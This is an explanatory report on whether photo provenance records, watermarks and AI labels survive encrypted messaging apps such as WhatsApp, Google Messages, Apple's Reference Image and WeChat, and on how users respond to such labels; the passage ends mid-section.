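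Software can also estimate from a picture's appearance whether AI made it, without a watermark. Such detectors do poorly on files handled in ways common in chats. In one comparison that Jia and colleagues summarize, several established methods detected between 0.1% and 46.3% of AI images after someone redigitized them, for instance by photographing a screen.

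## Can a stripped record be recovered without revealing what people are sharing?

When a messaging app discards a picture's manifest, the recipient's device may still be able to fetch a copy of the manifest from a database, if the publisher stored one there. The device normally has to identify the picture to the database, which is the kind of information end-to-end encryption keeps from servers. Engineers can reduce the information the database receives or hide the query from it, but the methods differ in the resources they need and in the size of the collection they can search.

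### From a watermark back to a manifest

Suppose a news agency photographs the flooded street and its picture reaches the woman's brother through a chain of forwards. Under the scheme in C2PA's implementation guidance, recovery would work like this:

1. The agency embeds an identification number in the picture as a watermark, computes a fingerprint of the result, and signs a manifest that includes both.
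2. It stores a copy of the manifest in a repository, an online database that other people's software can query.
3. A messaging app recompresses the picture and drops the embedded manifest.
4. The brother's client reads the number from the watermark and sends it to the repository, which returns the manifest.
5. The client verifies the signature, computes a fingerprint of the picture it received, and compares that with the fingerprint in the manifest.
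6. If the two are close enough, the client shows the record, ideally with a thumbnail of the original.

If the client finds no watermark, it can search the repository by fingerprint. Different pictures sometimes have similar fingerprints, so C2PA advises letting the user compare the results by eye.

C2PA recommends letting creators decide whether to store their manifests. News agencies and AI companies have reasons to store theirs, but someone photographing their own street probably doesn't, so recovery would mainly help with professional and AI-made pictures.

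*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested freely available tools on the same altered files. A watermark gave the right number for 62% of altered images, a fingerprint found the right original for 61%, and at least one of them worked for 69%. Many of the alterations were much harsher than an ordinary forward, and the fingerprints survived compression and resizing almost perfectly. The fingerprint worked better on pictures placed in a meme layout, and the watermark worked better on those with added text and emoji. Both failed on large crops and on pictures that filled only part of a screenshot. For audio, the best fingerprint identified 67% of altered recordings, while the watermark gave the right number for 24%.

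The agency has to compute its fingerprint after adding the watermark, because the watermark can change the fingerprint enough to prevent a match. With one standard fingerprinting method, 62% of watermarked images no longer matched their originals.

### Attacks on the comparison

The fingerprint check in step 5 is meant to catch someone who copies the agency's watermark onto another picture. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) simulated 2,000 such transfers and compared four fingerprinting models. SSCD, a model trained to recognize copies, rejected all of them. A general image-recognition model rejected only 21%, because it gave similar fingerprints to pictures of similar things.

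These were random pairs of pictures, and a capable attacker would choose more carefully. Kazempourradi and colleagues slightly altered unrelated pictures to make them match a chosen target. When they could change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, 97% of their forgeries matched their targets under SSCD. Meta's PDQ, a simpler fingerprint, was much harder to forge but also much worse at recognizing cropped copies. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that such false matches can let a crafted picture inherit a legitimate provenance record.

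Awan and Collomosse propose hiding the agency's fingerprint so that attackers can't target it. The agency's server would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that its fingerprint is close to the recipient's. But an attacker who has the original picture and the fingerprinting model can compute the hidden fingerprint, so hiding it helps only if the model is secret. Making the proof takes the server about six seconds with SSCD. It also requires the recipient's fingerprint, so the method exposes the recipient's data to the server.

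### Which results Microsoft trusts

The 60 combinations of results that Young and colleagues assessed at Microsoft divide as follows:

| Confidence | Combinations | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The hash matches an embedded manifest (16), or one found through a watermark (4) |
| Low | 10 | A watermark leads to a manifest, but the hash does not match |
| Lowest | 18 | Only a fingerprint leads to a possible match |
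| Cannot be asserted | 12 | Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint leads to a match |

A recompressed picture with a working watermark is in the "low" group, even if its fingerprint also matches. Young and colleagues point out that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. For example, a photographed ballot count with one digit altered could pass both the watermark and fingerprint checks.

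The study's "reversal" attacks make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. One is the trivial AI edit described earlier, which gives a genuine photograph an accurate record of AI use. Young and colleagues suggest countering it by showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the edited area. A recovered manifest can supply the thumbnail and the edit's location, which a watermark alone can't.

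In the opposite attack, the deceiver strips the marks from an AI-generated picture, takes a screenshot, and signs it as a camera photograph with a certificate stolen from someone's device. Checking software will catch this only if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. In a third attack, the deceiver changes the date in unsigned metadata, and poorly designed checking software displays the false date as fact.

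An app that strips manifests would also remove the false camera record. To get that record to recipients, the deceiver would have to put it in a repository and embed a watermark pointing to it. A repository that accepts manifests from anyone is therefore riskier than one open only to known publishers.

Repositories can also expose some forgeries. In an example from C2PA's guidance, Mallory replaces the manifest on Alice's old protest video with a new one to pass the video off as recent. A news producer searches by fingerprint, finds Alice's original manifest and sees that its timestamp is earlier. Software that stopped at the first valid manifest would miss the forgery.

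For recompressed pictures, an app could pair the thumbnail comparison suggested earlier with a cautious label such as "This looks like a photograph the agency published in 2019. Compare."

### What a lookup gives away

A watermark number can identify a single picture. If the brother's client sends that number to the agency's repository, the agency learns that someone at his internet address has the photograph, and when he opened it. If every client did this automatically, the agency could see where the picture was spreading. A publisher could also put a different number in each copy it gave out and use the lookups to trace a leak.

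C2PA recommends computing the watermark number or fingerprint on the user's device and asking the user before querying a repository. This keeps the picture on the device, but the query still shows the repository's operator which picture the user asked about.

A fingerprint can also reveal what someone is sharing. A server operator can compare it with the fingerprints of known pictures, as Hua, Namavari and colleagues (2021) explain in *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing*. Even when the picture is unknown, its fingerprint reveals a little about it. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained software to turn fingerprints back into thumbnails, and the thumbnails made from the more detailed fingerprints showed recognizable colors, layouts and types of object.

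Recovering a record can also expose the person who made the picture. A photographer might remove her location from a manifest before sharing a picture, but a recipient could still find an earlier version in a repository that includes it. C2PA therefore recommends letting creators delete or redact stored manifests. WITNESS, a human rights organization, warns in its report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* that provenance systems could increase surveillance if they lack the right safeguards.

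Awan and Collomosse's software can prove that a camera recorded a position within, say, 50 kilometers of a city without revealing the position itself. In their tests, such a proof took 0.64 seconds to make on a laptop and occupied 768 bytes. A proof like this could expose a flood picture from the wrong country without revealing the photographer's street. A service that answered unlimited questions about a picture's location would let someone narrow it down, so the photographer should choose one claim and publish only that.

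### Letting the user send the item out

The simplest safeguard is to look nothing up until the user asks. A recipient who doubts a picture can send it to a tipline, upload it to a web checker or run a reverse image search, and everything else in the chat stays private.

The recipient gives up a lot of privacy for that one item. A WhatsApp tipline receives the item and can see the recipient's phone number. Hua and colleagues describe a WhatsApp feature for sending an image to Google's reverse search, which revealed the image to both companies without giving the original sender a say.

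Web checkers may not recover a stripped record either. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app allows about ten image checks a day and can read a manifest inside an uploaded file, but it does not support manifests stored elsewhere. The app therefore can't restore a record that WhatsApp has stripped, although it may find a SynthID watermark.

Tiplines offer a human judgment on the claim, which is often more useful than a provenance record. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) notes that WhatsApp has encouraged fact-checkers to set up tiplines. The tipline that Kazemi and colleagues studied received 157,995 messages in four months around India's 2019 election. It covered popular text messages much less well than popular images. People sent it only 23% of the texts shared more than 100 times in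 the public groups studied.

About 80% of the most shared tenth of images reached the tipline before they appeared in the monitored public groups, compared with about half of all images. For text claims, half of all submissions arrived within five hours on average, and 90% within about five days.

These figures measure when people asked, and fact-checkers need time to answer. Kazemi and colleagues found that 38.9% of image shares in the public groups came after someone had sent the image to the tipline. An instant and perfectly effective response could have prevented at most those shares. Some users wrote again because they had not yet received an answer.

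Fact-checkers can also use tipline submissions to help people who never doubted a rumor, for instance through a list of debunked pictures on every phone.

### Checking a list on the phone

*Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* proposes that WhatsApp collect fingerprints of images that fact-checkers have found false and send the same list to every phone. The app would check each image against the list before encrypting it and again after decrypting it, without sending any query off the phone, and would warn the user if it found a match.

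To estimate the benefit, the researchers looked for fact-checked false images in public political groups and counted how many shares came after the first fact-check:

| Country | False images | Shares | Shares after the fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2018 | 135 | 2,209 | 40.7% |
| India, 2019 | 205 | 2,944 | 82.2% |

One Indian image accounts for over 1,000 of the shares, and without it the Indian figure falls to 71.7%. These figures are upper limits on what warnings could have prevented, because people can ignore a warning. The sample also favors images popular enough to attract a fact-checker. In the private groups described earlier, fact-checkers had already debunked about a third of the false viral messages, which suggests a smaller benefit.

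The list would be small. A PDQ fingerprint is 32 bytes, so 100,000 debunked images would need about 3 megabytes. The proposal suggests shrinking the list further with a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item is in a set. But a standard Bloom filter finds only exact matches, and a recompressed picture often has a slightly different fingerprint, so the filter could miss many copies of listed images.

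False alarms would be harder to control. If the list holds *N* images and any two unrelated pictures match with probability *p*, then:

expected false matches per picture checked = N × p

If the list holds 100,000 images and *p* is one in ten million, about one picture in 100 will match falsely. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues on a collection of about that size, PDQ wrongly matched 1% of new pictures. WhatsApp reported in 2017 that its users sent 4.5 billion images a day, so a 1% false-match rate would produce about 45 million false matches daily.

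The test collection came from a product catalog full of near-identical designs, so matching would probably work better on family photos. It might not work better on memes, because two memes can share a portrait and layout, one with a real quote and the other with an invented one, and their fingerprints may be too similar to tell apart. A stricter threshold would reduce such errors but miss more altered copies, and PDQ already missed every picture that had lost 30% of its width and height to cropping.

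A downloaded list works for a limited set of debunked images, or perhaps the archives of a few news agencies, but it can't hold every provenance record. Google has watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, and storing a 32-byte fingerprint for each would take about 3.2 terabytes. A simple "made with AI" notice needs no list or repository because the watermark itself can carry that message. However, reading the watermark requires a decoder on the phone, which makes the watermark easier to attack, as the previous section explained.

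### Asking a server without showing it the question

Secure two-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets a phone and a server check whether an item matches one in the server's database without revealing their data to each other. Hua and colleagues report that one leading system took about 27 seconds per picture to search a million images, not counting network delays, and missed almost 17% of slightly altered copies.

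Their own method gives up a little privacy to gain speed:

1. The phone computes a 256-bit PDQ fingerprint of the picture.
2. It picks some of the bits at random and deliberately flips a few of them.
3. It sends those bits and their positions to the server.
4. The server returns a "bucket" of every entry that roughly agrees with them.
5. The phone compares the full fingerprint with the bucket and tells only the user the result.

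In tests with real social media images, buckets held 9.3% of the database on average and included the right match at least 95% of the time. A full check against about 8.4 million images took under half a second.

But if buckets in the larger database are the same relative size, each would hold 9.3% of 8.4 million fingerprints, or about 25 megabytes. The phone would download that much to check a photograph that WhatsApp had reduced to perhaps 0.3 megabytes. Checking the bucket through two-party computation instead would also keep the list secret, but it would take longer.

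The privacy protection is also limited. Hua and colleagues chose settings under which a server trying to spot one particular picture would be right in less than half of the cases it flagged. That may be enough for someone checking a health rumor, but if a government wants to know who received a protest video, a list on which 40% of the names are correct is still dangerous. The guarantee also mainly covers a single query, and Hua and colleagues warn that the results depend on the data. When a picture goes viral, members of the same group may all check it within minutes, and the server could combine their queries.

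A watermark could make private lookup less resource-intensive. Private fingerprint searches take a lot of computation because the match is only approximate, but practical methods already exist for private exact-match searches. If error correction lets the phone read a watermark's number perfectly, the lookup becomes an exact search. The phone could then fetch the manifest by private information retrieval, in which a server returns a record without learning which one. Neither Hua and colleagues nor C2PA's guidance gives figures for the resources this would require with billions of manifests. The thumbnail would have to come in the same private response, because fetching it from the publisher's website would reveal the picture.

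### Sealed server hardware

The phone could also send its query to a server that the operator can't look inside. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta introduced in 2025 for AI features such as summaries of unread messages, works this way. Special processors keep the data in memory encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine. Before sending anything, the phone checks a statement, signed by the server's hardware, of which software the server is running. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address.

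A provenance service built like this could hold a large database and a secret watermark decoder, avoiding a phone's storage limits and the danger of publishing the decoder. It could also use slower, more accurate fingerprints. But fetching a manifest from an outside repository would expose the request to that repository, so the service would need its own copy or a private retrieval method.

Users would have to trust the chipmaker, the published software and the people who inspect it. Researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of hardware, often by physically tampering with a machine, and a data center's operator has physical access. As with Google's public checker, limiting the number of checks would make attacks on the watermark harder, but the service would have to count each user's checks without learning who the user is.

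| Approach | What leaves the phone | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sends the item | The whole item | Items that somebody doubts | Misses whatever people believe |
| Downloaded list | Nothing | Debunked images | Limited size, and anyone can study the list |
| Private lookup | A disguised query | Larger collections | Heavy data use or long delays |
| Sealed server | An encrypted picture or query | Secret decoders and very large collections | Trust in hardware and its operator |

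### Is a private warning still client-side scanning?

Client-side scanning means checking content on a person's own device, before encryption or after decryption. The dispute over it intensified in 2021, when Apple proposed comparing photos due to be uploaded to its cloud storage with known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would have been able to see the matching images once their number passed a threshold.

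In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) oppose scanning of this kind, which they define as a system that reveals targeted material to the authorities but lets little or no other information leave the device. They reject supporters' argument that doing the work on the device protects privacy. They say the scanning can fail, criminals can evade it, and those in control can abuse it. In their view, it creates serious risks for everyone and offers doubtful help to the police.

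Hua and colleagues, writing a month earlier, distinguished systems that report to a company from systems that inform only the user. For child abuse images, a warning may be useless because the recipient may want the material. On this view, a warning about a false picture is more like a spam notice than a police search, because people who receive a rumor usually don't want to be fooled and the app can leave the decision to them.

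The distinction answers the objection about reporting, as long as the app tells nobody else. But the fact-check list proposal would let WhatsApp's parent company keep optional statistics on matches and on users who repeatedly send false images. Under the same proposal, the app could also block flagged pictures from being forwarded. These additions would turn the private warning into a system of monitoring and censorship, even though the fingerprint matching would stay the same.

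Even if the result stays private, whoever controls the list could mislabel pictures. A government could press the company to mark a genuine picture of police violence as false. This would do less harm than deleting the picture, since recipients would still see it, but many might believe the label. Hua and colleagues leave open how to stop a dishonest server from flagging innocent images. A downloaded list helps because outsiders can confirm that everyone receives the same one and test known pictures against it. Letting users choose whose list to install would also weaken any single authority.

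Critics also fear that once a warning system compares every picture with a list, an update could make it report the matches. Hua and colleagues reply that activists can examine the software on their own phones and notice such a change. This safeguard is weaker on WhatsApp, which does not publish its source code, than on an open-source app. New components on the phone also create more opportunities for security breaches, a drawback acknowledged in the fact-check proposal.

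These objections apply much less to a client that reads a manifest or watermark in the file and displays what it finds. Such a client has no list of forbidden pictures and sends no query. It works much like WhatsApp's client, which already reads the hop count and shows "Forwarded many times". An app maker could therefore run this check automatically on every picture and look up a missing record only when the user taps a button.

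## Which messaging apps and phones show provenance today?

Since September 2026, Google Messages, the standard texting app on many Android phones, has let people read a file's C2PA record inside an encrypted chat. It is the clearest working example so far, though recipients see the record only if they look for it. WhatsApp's new AI label covers its public channels but not private chats. Apple has its own way to prove that an iPhone took a photo, but for now it works mainly between Apple devices.

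| Service or phone | Can the company read the content? | What people can see in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Messages on Android | Not in encrypted RCS chats | A file's C2PA record, after a few taps |
| WhatsApp private chats | No | Forwarding tags |
| WhatsApp channels | Yes | An "AI content" tag, in some countries |
| iPhone 18 Pro | No | Proof of capture, for photos taken in a special mode |
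| Signal | No | Apparently nothing |
| Telegram | Yes, in ordinary chats | Apparently nothing |
| WeChat | Yes | AI labels on published posts, under Chinese rules |

### Reading a record in Google Messages

Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, describes the steps:

1. Press and hold the message that contains the photo, video or recording.
2. Tap "Info".
3. Scroll down to "How this was made".

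That part of the screen shows the recipient whether a camera or microphone captured the file, and whether someone edited it with AI or with other tools. Some editing programs record that they changed a picture but not whether they used AI. Messages then displays "may have been edited by AI tools", so a picture with a harmless touch-up could get the same notice as one with a fake crowd added.

In June, Android Authority found other wordings in unfinished code for the app, including "Parts of this screenshot or recording may include AI content". Sood does not list that notice among the messages in the finished version. If Google releases it, it could help with screenshots, which otherwise lose the original's manifest.

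The feature works only in the Android app, not in Google Messages for the web. The "How this was made" heading does not appear if a file has no record, and Sood rightly warns against treating its absence as a sign of authenticity.

Google Photos uses the same heading. According to its help page, the app names the companies that signed the record, starting with the most recent. It reads only versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard and, like the Gemini app, does not fetch manifests stored elsewhere. If someone changed the file without updating the record, Photos displays an error. If a messaging app recompressed a picture and copied the old manifest into it, users would therefore probably see an error instead of the picture's history.

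Google Photos also creates records, but when a user edits a photo that has none, it adds one only if the edit used AI. On most phones, then, an untouched snapshot has no record, and neither does a picture that someone doctored in an older program, but a photo has one if someone used AI to erase a passer-by. Recipients could come to associate the heading with AI, even though it is meant for genuine pictures too. Google's newer phones avoid this problem. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) reports that the Pixel 10's camera app attaches Content Credentials to every photo it takes.

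### Does the record survive an RCS chat?

Klosowski explains that chats between Google Messages and Apple's Messages app have been end-to-end encrypted by default since May 2026 if the carrier supports both RCS and its encryption. Encryption doesn't damage a picture's manifest, but the sender's app might if it recompresses the picture before encrypting it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether manifests survive being sent this way. The feature is some evidence that they do, because Google would have little reason to build a manifest reader into an app that always destroyed manifests. But they might survive only at certain quality settings, or only between Android phones. *How To Send High-Quality Images And Videos From Android To iPhone* (Peachey, 2026) lists RCS among the ways to send a photo without losing resolution. That is encouraging but inconclusive, since a client can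 recompress a photo without reducing its resolution.

An iPhone user who receives a Pixel photo would probably see no provenance record in Apple's app, even if the file arrived intact, because the new display is part of Google's Android app. They could save the picture and open it in Google Photos for iPhone, which has a "How this was made" section, but few people will do that with a picture they have no reason to doubt.

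Someone could test in an afternoon whether manifests survive forwarding over encrypted RCS. They would send a Pixel 10 photo to an Android phone and an iPhone, forward it from each, and compare the hash of every copy with the original's. If the hashes matched, honest forwarders on RCS would already be passing manifests along intact, and iPhones would mainly lack a way to display them.

### Most pictures have no record to read

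Even an app that could read every provenance manifest would find few in news images. IPTC found 15 manifests in 6,845 news images (0.22%), and four of those were on its own website. Without those four, the share is about 0.16%.

OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva, a design service, two. Apart from IPTC, none of the signers was a camera maker or a news organization, so the sample contains almost none of the signed press photographs that could help counter old pictures with false captions. The sites that published the images were mostly small outlets in countries such as Kyrgyzstan, Mauritania and Chad, and some may not have known that the files contained manifests.

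Of the 15 manifests, 13 were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image. IPTC says such mismatches typically happen when a website's content delivery network re-encodes its images. These news sites can read every file they publish, so encryption did not cause the missing records.

The count rose from May to mid-June, reaching 15, and was still 15 in the July run. The numbers are so small that one newspaper changing its software could double the total again.

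### WhatsApp's label for channels

WhatsApp's channels are public and not end-to-end encrypted, so the company can read the posts. In late August 2026, WhatsApp began giving some channel administrators an "Add AI content label" option, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026). When an administrator presses and holds a post and chooses the option, a small "AI content" tag appears in the corner of the message. Followers see the tag without tapping anything, so it is much easier to notice than Google's record.

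The label mostly depends on the administrator's honesty. WhatsApp may also detect AI-made media and add the label itself, but WABetaInfo does not explain how. An administrator who adds the label cannot remove it, even if they added it by mistake.

According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* (2026), WhatsApp's definition of AI content covers all media that people create or alter with AI. If the woman with the flooded street used AI to brighten her photograph and posted it on a channel, she would have to give it the same tag as a computer-generated flood. The article suggests that followers who see the tag will understand that no camera captured the picture, but under WhatsApp's definition that would often be wrong.

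At the end of August, the option was available only in certain countries, and only to some beta testers and users there. Administrators in those countries see a banner saying that they must label AI content. WhatsApp had not listed the countries or given a date for a wider release.

WABetaInfo doesn't mention whether the tag stays on a post when someone forwards it into a private chat. If the tag is lost, recipients can still see it on the original by following the link that WhatsApp adds to forwarded channel posts. The link is lost too if someone saves the picture and sends it as a new message.

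WhatsApp could keep the tag on forwarded copies despite encryption, because the client could include it in the encrypted message beside the forward count. WhatsApp could also offer the "Add AI content label" button in private chats, since senders can label their own pictures without the company reading them. The button would help honest senders disclose AI-made pictures, but someone spreading a fake would presumably not use it.

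### Apple Reference Image

Apple announced its own system with the iPhone 18 Pro on 9 September 2026. The system certifies photographs that a camera really took and has nothing to do with the SynthID watermark that Apple adds to AI images. A post by Apple (2026) and an analysis by Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describe how it works:

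1. The photographer chooses Reference mode, and the camera sensor restarts in a state in which its software cannot alter the pixels.
2. The sensor signs the raw pixels with a private key that never leaves it. A security chip elsewhere in the phone signs a few other details, such as the zoom.
3. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative".
4. If the photographer later chooses to "develop" the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers designed so that even Apple can't see the data. Software there checks the signatures and turns the raw data into a viewable picture with as little processing as possible.
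5. Apple signs that picture.

The photographer gets an ordinary photo, which she can edit freely, and a reference image that shows what the sensor captured. Anyone with both can compare them.

Apple signs pictures inside the sensor because cameras normally process a picture heavily before signing it. An attacker who controls the phone's software could insert false pixels during that processing, and the phone would then sign them. Gregory, who works at WITNESS and received a briefing from Apple before the launch, calls signing inside the sensor the most reliable capture method so far.

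Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so a stranger in a group chat cannot use it to tell which phone took a picture or whether two pictures came from the same phone. This partly addresses the earlier concern that signed records could expose an activist. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) pointed out that the protection depends on Apple's cloud.

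#### Proving when, but not where

Many phones take the date of a photo from a clock that the user can change. An iPhone in Reference mode instead uses signed timestamps from an Apple server. The phone requests a new one regularly, about every 15 minutes on average, and keeps the latest. After taking the picture it requests another. The time of capture must then lie between the two:

earlier timestamp ≤ time of capture ≤ later timestamp

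Suppose the flood knocks out the mobile network. The woman's phone receives its last timestamp at 8:50, she takes the photo at 11:00, and the phone reconnects at 18:00. The record proves only that she took the photo between 8:50 and 18:00, but that is enough to refute the claim that it shows the flood of 2019.

The system does not rely on location, which protects the photographer and avoids the forged locations that Golaszewski demonstrated on Google's Pixel 10 Pro. As a result, however, a reference image cannot refute a false claim about where a flood happened.

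Photographing a screen is a more serious problem. If someone displays an AI-made picture or an old photo on a good monitor and photographs it in Reference mode, the sensor will sign the image as a real capture. An old photo would also gain a new date. Apple runs a private AI model that checks whether the raw data looks like the output of its sensors, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical description doesn't say whether the model detects pictures of screens. The developers quoted by InfoQ raised the same objection.

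According to passages quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor if it discovers a fraud. Gregory explains that it can also revoke all of a sensor's photos if they drift too far from what such a sensor should produce. C2PA's checking software can also reject a stolen certificate, but Apple's version can revoke photos without naming the photographer. However, a mistake by the private model could discredit all of an innocent photographer's evidence at once.

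#### Sending a reference image to someone else

According to 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came...*, text in a test version of Apple's software described a system in which the recipient's Apple device would check a shared picture locally, without identifying it to Apple. This arrangement suits an encrypted chat best because nobody outside the conversation learns what is in it.

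The data sent with a photo depends on the sharing method, such as AirDrop or Messages, and on the version of the photo. If the sender chooses to share "All Photos Data", the transfer may include identifiers for her phone and parts of the picture she had cropped out. Apple meant its shared signature to hide these details, so choosing this option by mistake could expose her. A separate option, "Transfer with Provenance", keeps the reference data when she copies photos to a computer by cable.

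The proof is unlikely to last outside Apple's own apps. Apple's signature would presumably no longer match a picture after WhatsApp or Telegram recompressed it. Those apps also probably wouldn't send the reference image along with the edited photo unless their makers added support. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) mentions tools that let other companies' apps display reference images, and Gregory reports that Apple has promised future viewers from other companies.

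Apple did not build the system on C2PA, which it criticizes for attaching records after capture. As a result, Google Messages probably can't read a reference image, and Apple's Messages probably doesn't display a Pixel photo's manifest. The two companies agreed on how to encrypt texts between their phones, but a signed photo sent between them may still arrive with no readable proof of its origin.

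For now the feature will cover very few of the pictures in circulation. It works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, the photographer has to turn it on before taking the picture, and iClarified reports restrictions at launch in China and the European Union. It could still help a reporter or human rights investigator prove that a particular photograph is real.

### Signal and Telegram

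Neither Signal nor Telegram appears to display C2PA manifests or its own AI labels in chats. Signal publishes its client's source code, so outside developers could build a version that keeps and displays manifests, and show that it doesn't weaken the encryption. But that version would be of little use if everyone else's app removed the manifests before the files reached it.

Telegram is the more informative of the two because it does not end-to-end encrypt ordinary chats. If encryption were the main reason chats lack provenance labels, Telegram would be one of the first apps to show them.

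### What happens when a company can read everything

Public social platforms offer a better test of that idea, because they have promised to label AI content and can inspect what users post. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on several large platforms. The platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of them, and some of the unlabeled posts were made with the platforms' own AI tools.

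In a smaller test in October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put that notice in the description, where they might not look.

The Post's test used a single video, so it illustrates the problem but can't give a reliable failure rate. Indicator's sample is large enough to show that the failures were not isolated. Both tests date from 2025, and adoption of SynthID has since given platforms a stronger signal to look for. Still, the tests are strong evidence that platforms able to see content don't necessarily label it. If WhatsApp gave up encryption and performed as well as the platforms in Indicator's test, about 70% of AI-made pictures would still arrive without a label. The real share might be higher, because Indicator posted its files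 directly, while a picture forwarded in a chat may already have been screenshotted and passed through several other apps.

A company with access to content can more easily run a secret watermark decoder and correct a false label on every copy at once. But reading a manifest requires neither, so the platforms in the Post's test had the least excuse for missing that check.

### WeChat and China's labeling rules

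WeChat resembles WhatsApp more closely than any public platform does. People use it for family and group chats and forward a lot of content, but its chats are not end-to-end encrypted, and its owner, Tencent, can inspect the messages. Since 1 September 2025, WeChat has operated under China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*.

The Measures require companies that offer AI generators to add two marks, a label that people can see or hear and a record in the file's metadata. Services that distribute content then have to check for the metadata, and what they tell the public depends on what they find:

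| What the service finds | What it has to tell people |
|---|---|
| A metadata record of AI generation | The content is AI-generated |
| No record, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

This design handles uncertainty sensibly because the check continues when a record is missing, and the label's wording weakens with the evidence. But a "suspected" label requires software that can recognize AI content without a mark, and such software is often unreliable on pictures from chats.

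The Measures also let a company that runs a generator give users a copy without the visible label on request, if the user accepts responsibility and the company keeps a log for at least six months. That copy should still have the metadata record, but messaging apps tend to remove metadata. The Measures forbid maliciously deleting labels, which may not cover an app that drops metadata while shrinking a photo.

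When the rules took effect, WeChat told users to declare AI-made content when they publish it and forbade them to remove or forge labels. This policy doesn't show what share of AI-made posts end up labeled. Someone could measure that by repeating Indicator's test, posting marked and unmarked files to public accounts and then forwarding them through a few group chats.

The forwarding step would be the most useful part, but the Measures refer to published content and informing the public. It is less clear what WeChat must do when one person sends a picture privately to another.

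If WeChat labeled most forwarded AI pictures, the reason could be Tencent's ability to read them or its legal duty to label published content, and the test could not separate the two. If most arrived without a label despite that access and duty, it would be hard to blame encryption for the same failure on WhatsApp.

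## Do people notice provenance labels and change what they believe or forward?

Labels that reach people usually make little difference. In survey experiments, telling people that AI made a picture slightly lowers their belief in the post and hardly changes whether they say they would share it. Labels also make people doubt true posts that have one and trust unlabeled posts a little more. Nobody appears to have tested a provenance label inside an encrypted chat, so the nearest evidence comes from imitation social media posts and from WhatsApp's "Forwarded" tag.

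A label can fail because the recipient doesn't notice it, misunderstands it, believes the picture anyway, or doubts the picture but still forwards it.

### Provenance records in a mock feed

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested provenance records modeled on C2PA with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants scrolled through an imitation of Twitter and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the claim attached to each picture or video. They then saw the same posts with a small icon that opened a record of the file's origin and edits, and rated them again.

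The records helped most with composites, which are pictures assembled from several sources. Agreement with the false claims attached to them fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. But about half of the participants saw a feed in which some records had a notice calling them incomplete or invalid, and those notices affected honest posts too:

| Record | Change in agreement, honest posts | Change in agreement, deceptive posts |
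|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Only four posts had faulty records, so the exact figures depend heavily on those posts, but a comparison between participants points the same way. Agreement with one honest news article fell by 1.16 points more among people who saw it with an invalid record than among those who saw it with a normal one.

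Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the reliability of a picture's provenance record with the reliability of the picture itself. A messaging app that recompressed photographs and then displayed the failed check would therefore make people distrust genuine pictures. This finding supports Young and colleagues' advice not to show uncertain results to the public.

### Noticing and understanding

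Experiments probably exaggerate how many people notice a label. Feng and colleagues showed participants the icon before the second round, and a couple of them said they would have missed it otherwise. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner under a single post, and some people still said they had not noticed it at first. In a chat, a label appears among dozens of other messages.

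*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the European Union, many of whom had not noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

How platforms display labels may be part of the reason. Young and colleagues shared an AI-made picture with Content Credentials on several platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn displayed an icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the person posting chose to add it, and viewers had to tap it for details. Seeing the details in Google Messages also takes several taps. People who already doubt a picture are the most likely to make that effort.

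People who notice a label often overestimate how well they understand it. Participants in the mock feed rated the icon's clarity at 4.1 out of 5, but their comments showed confusion. One thought Adobe's name in a record meant someone had manipulated the picture. Another was unsure whether "invalid" meant the file had failed a check or the check itself had gone wrong. Several wanted green for trustworthy and red for untrustworthy, although a provenance record can't establish whether content is trustworthy.

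### How much do labels change belief?

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post with a misleading AI-made image, either with or without a label. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary:

effect = (average with label − average without label) ÷ SD

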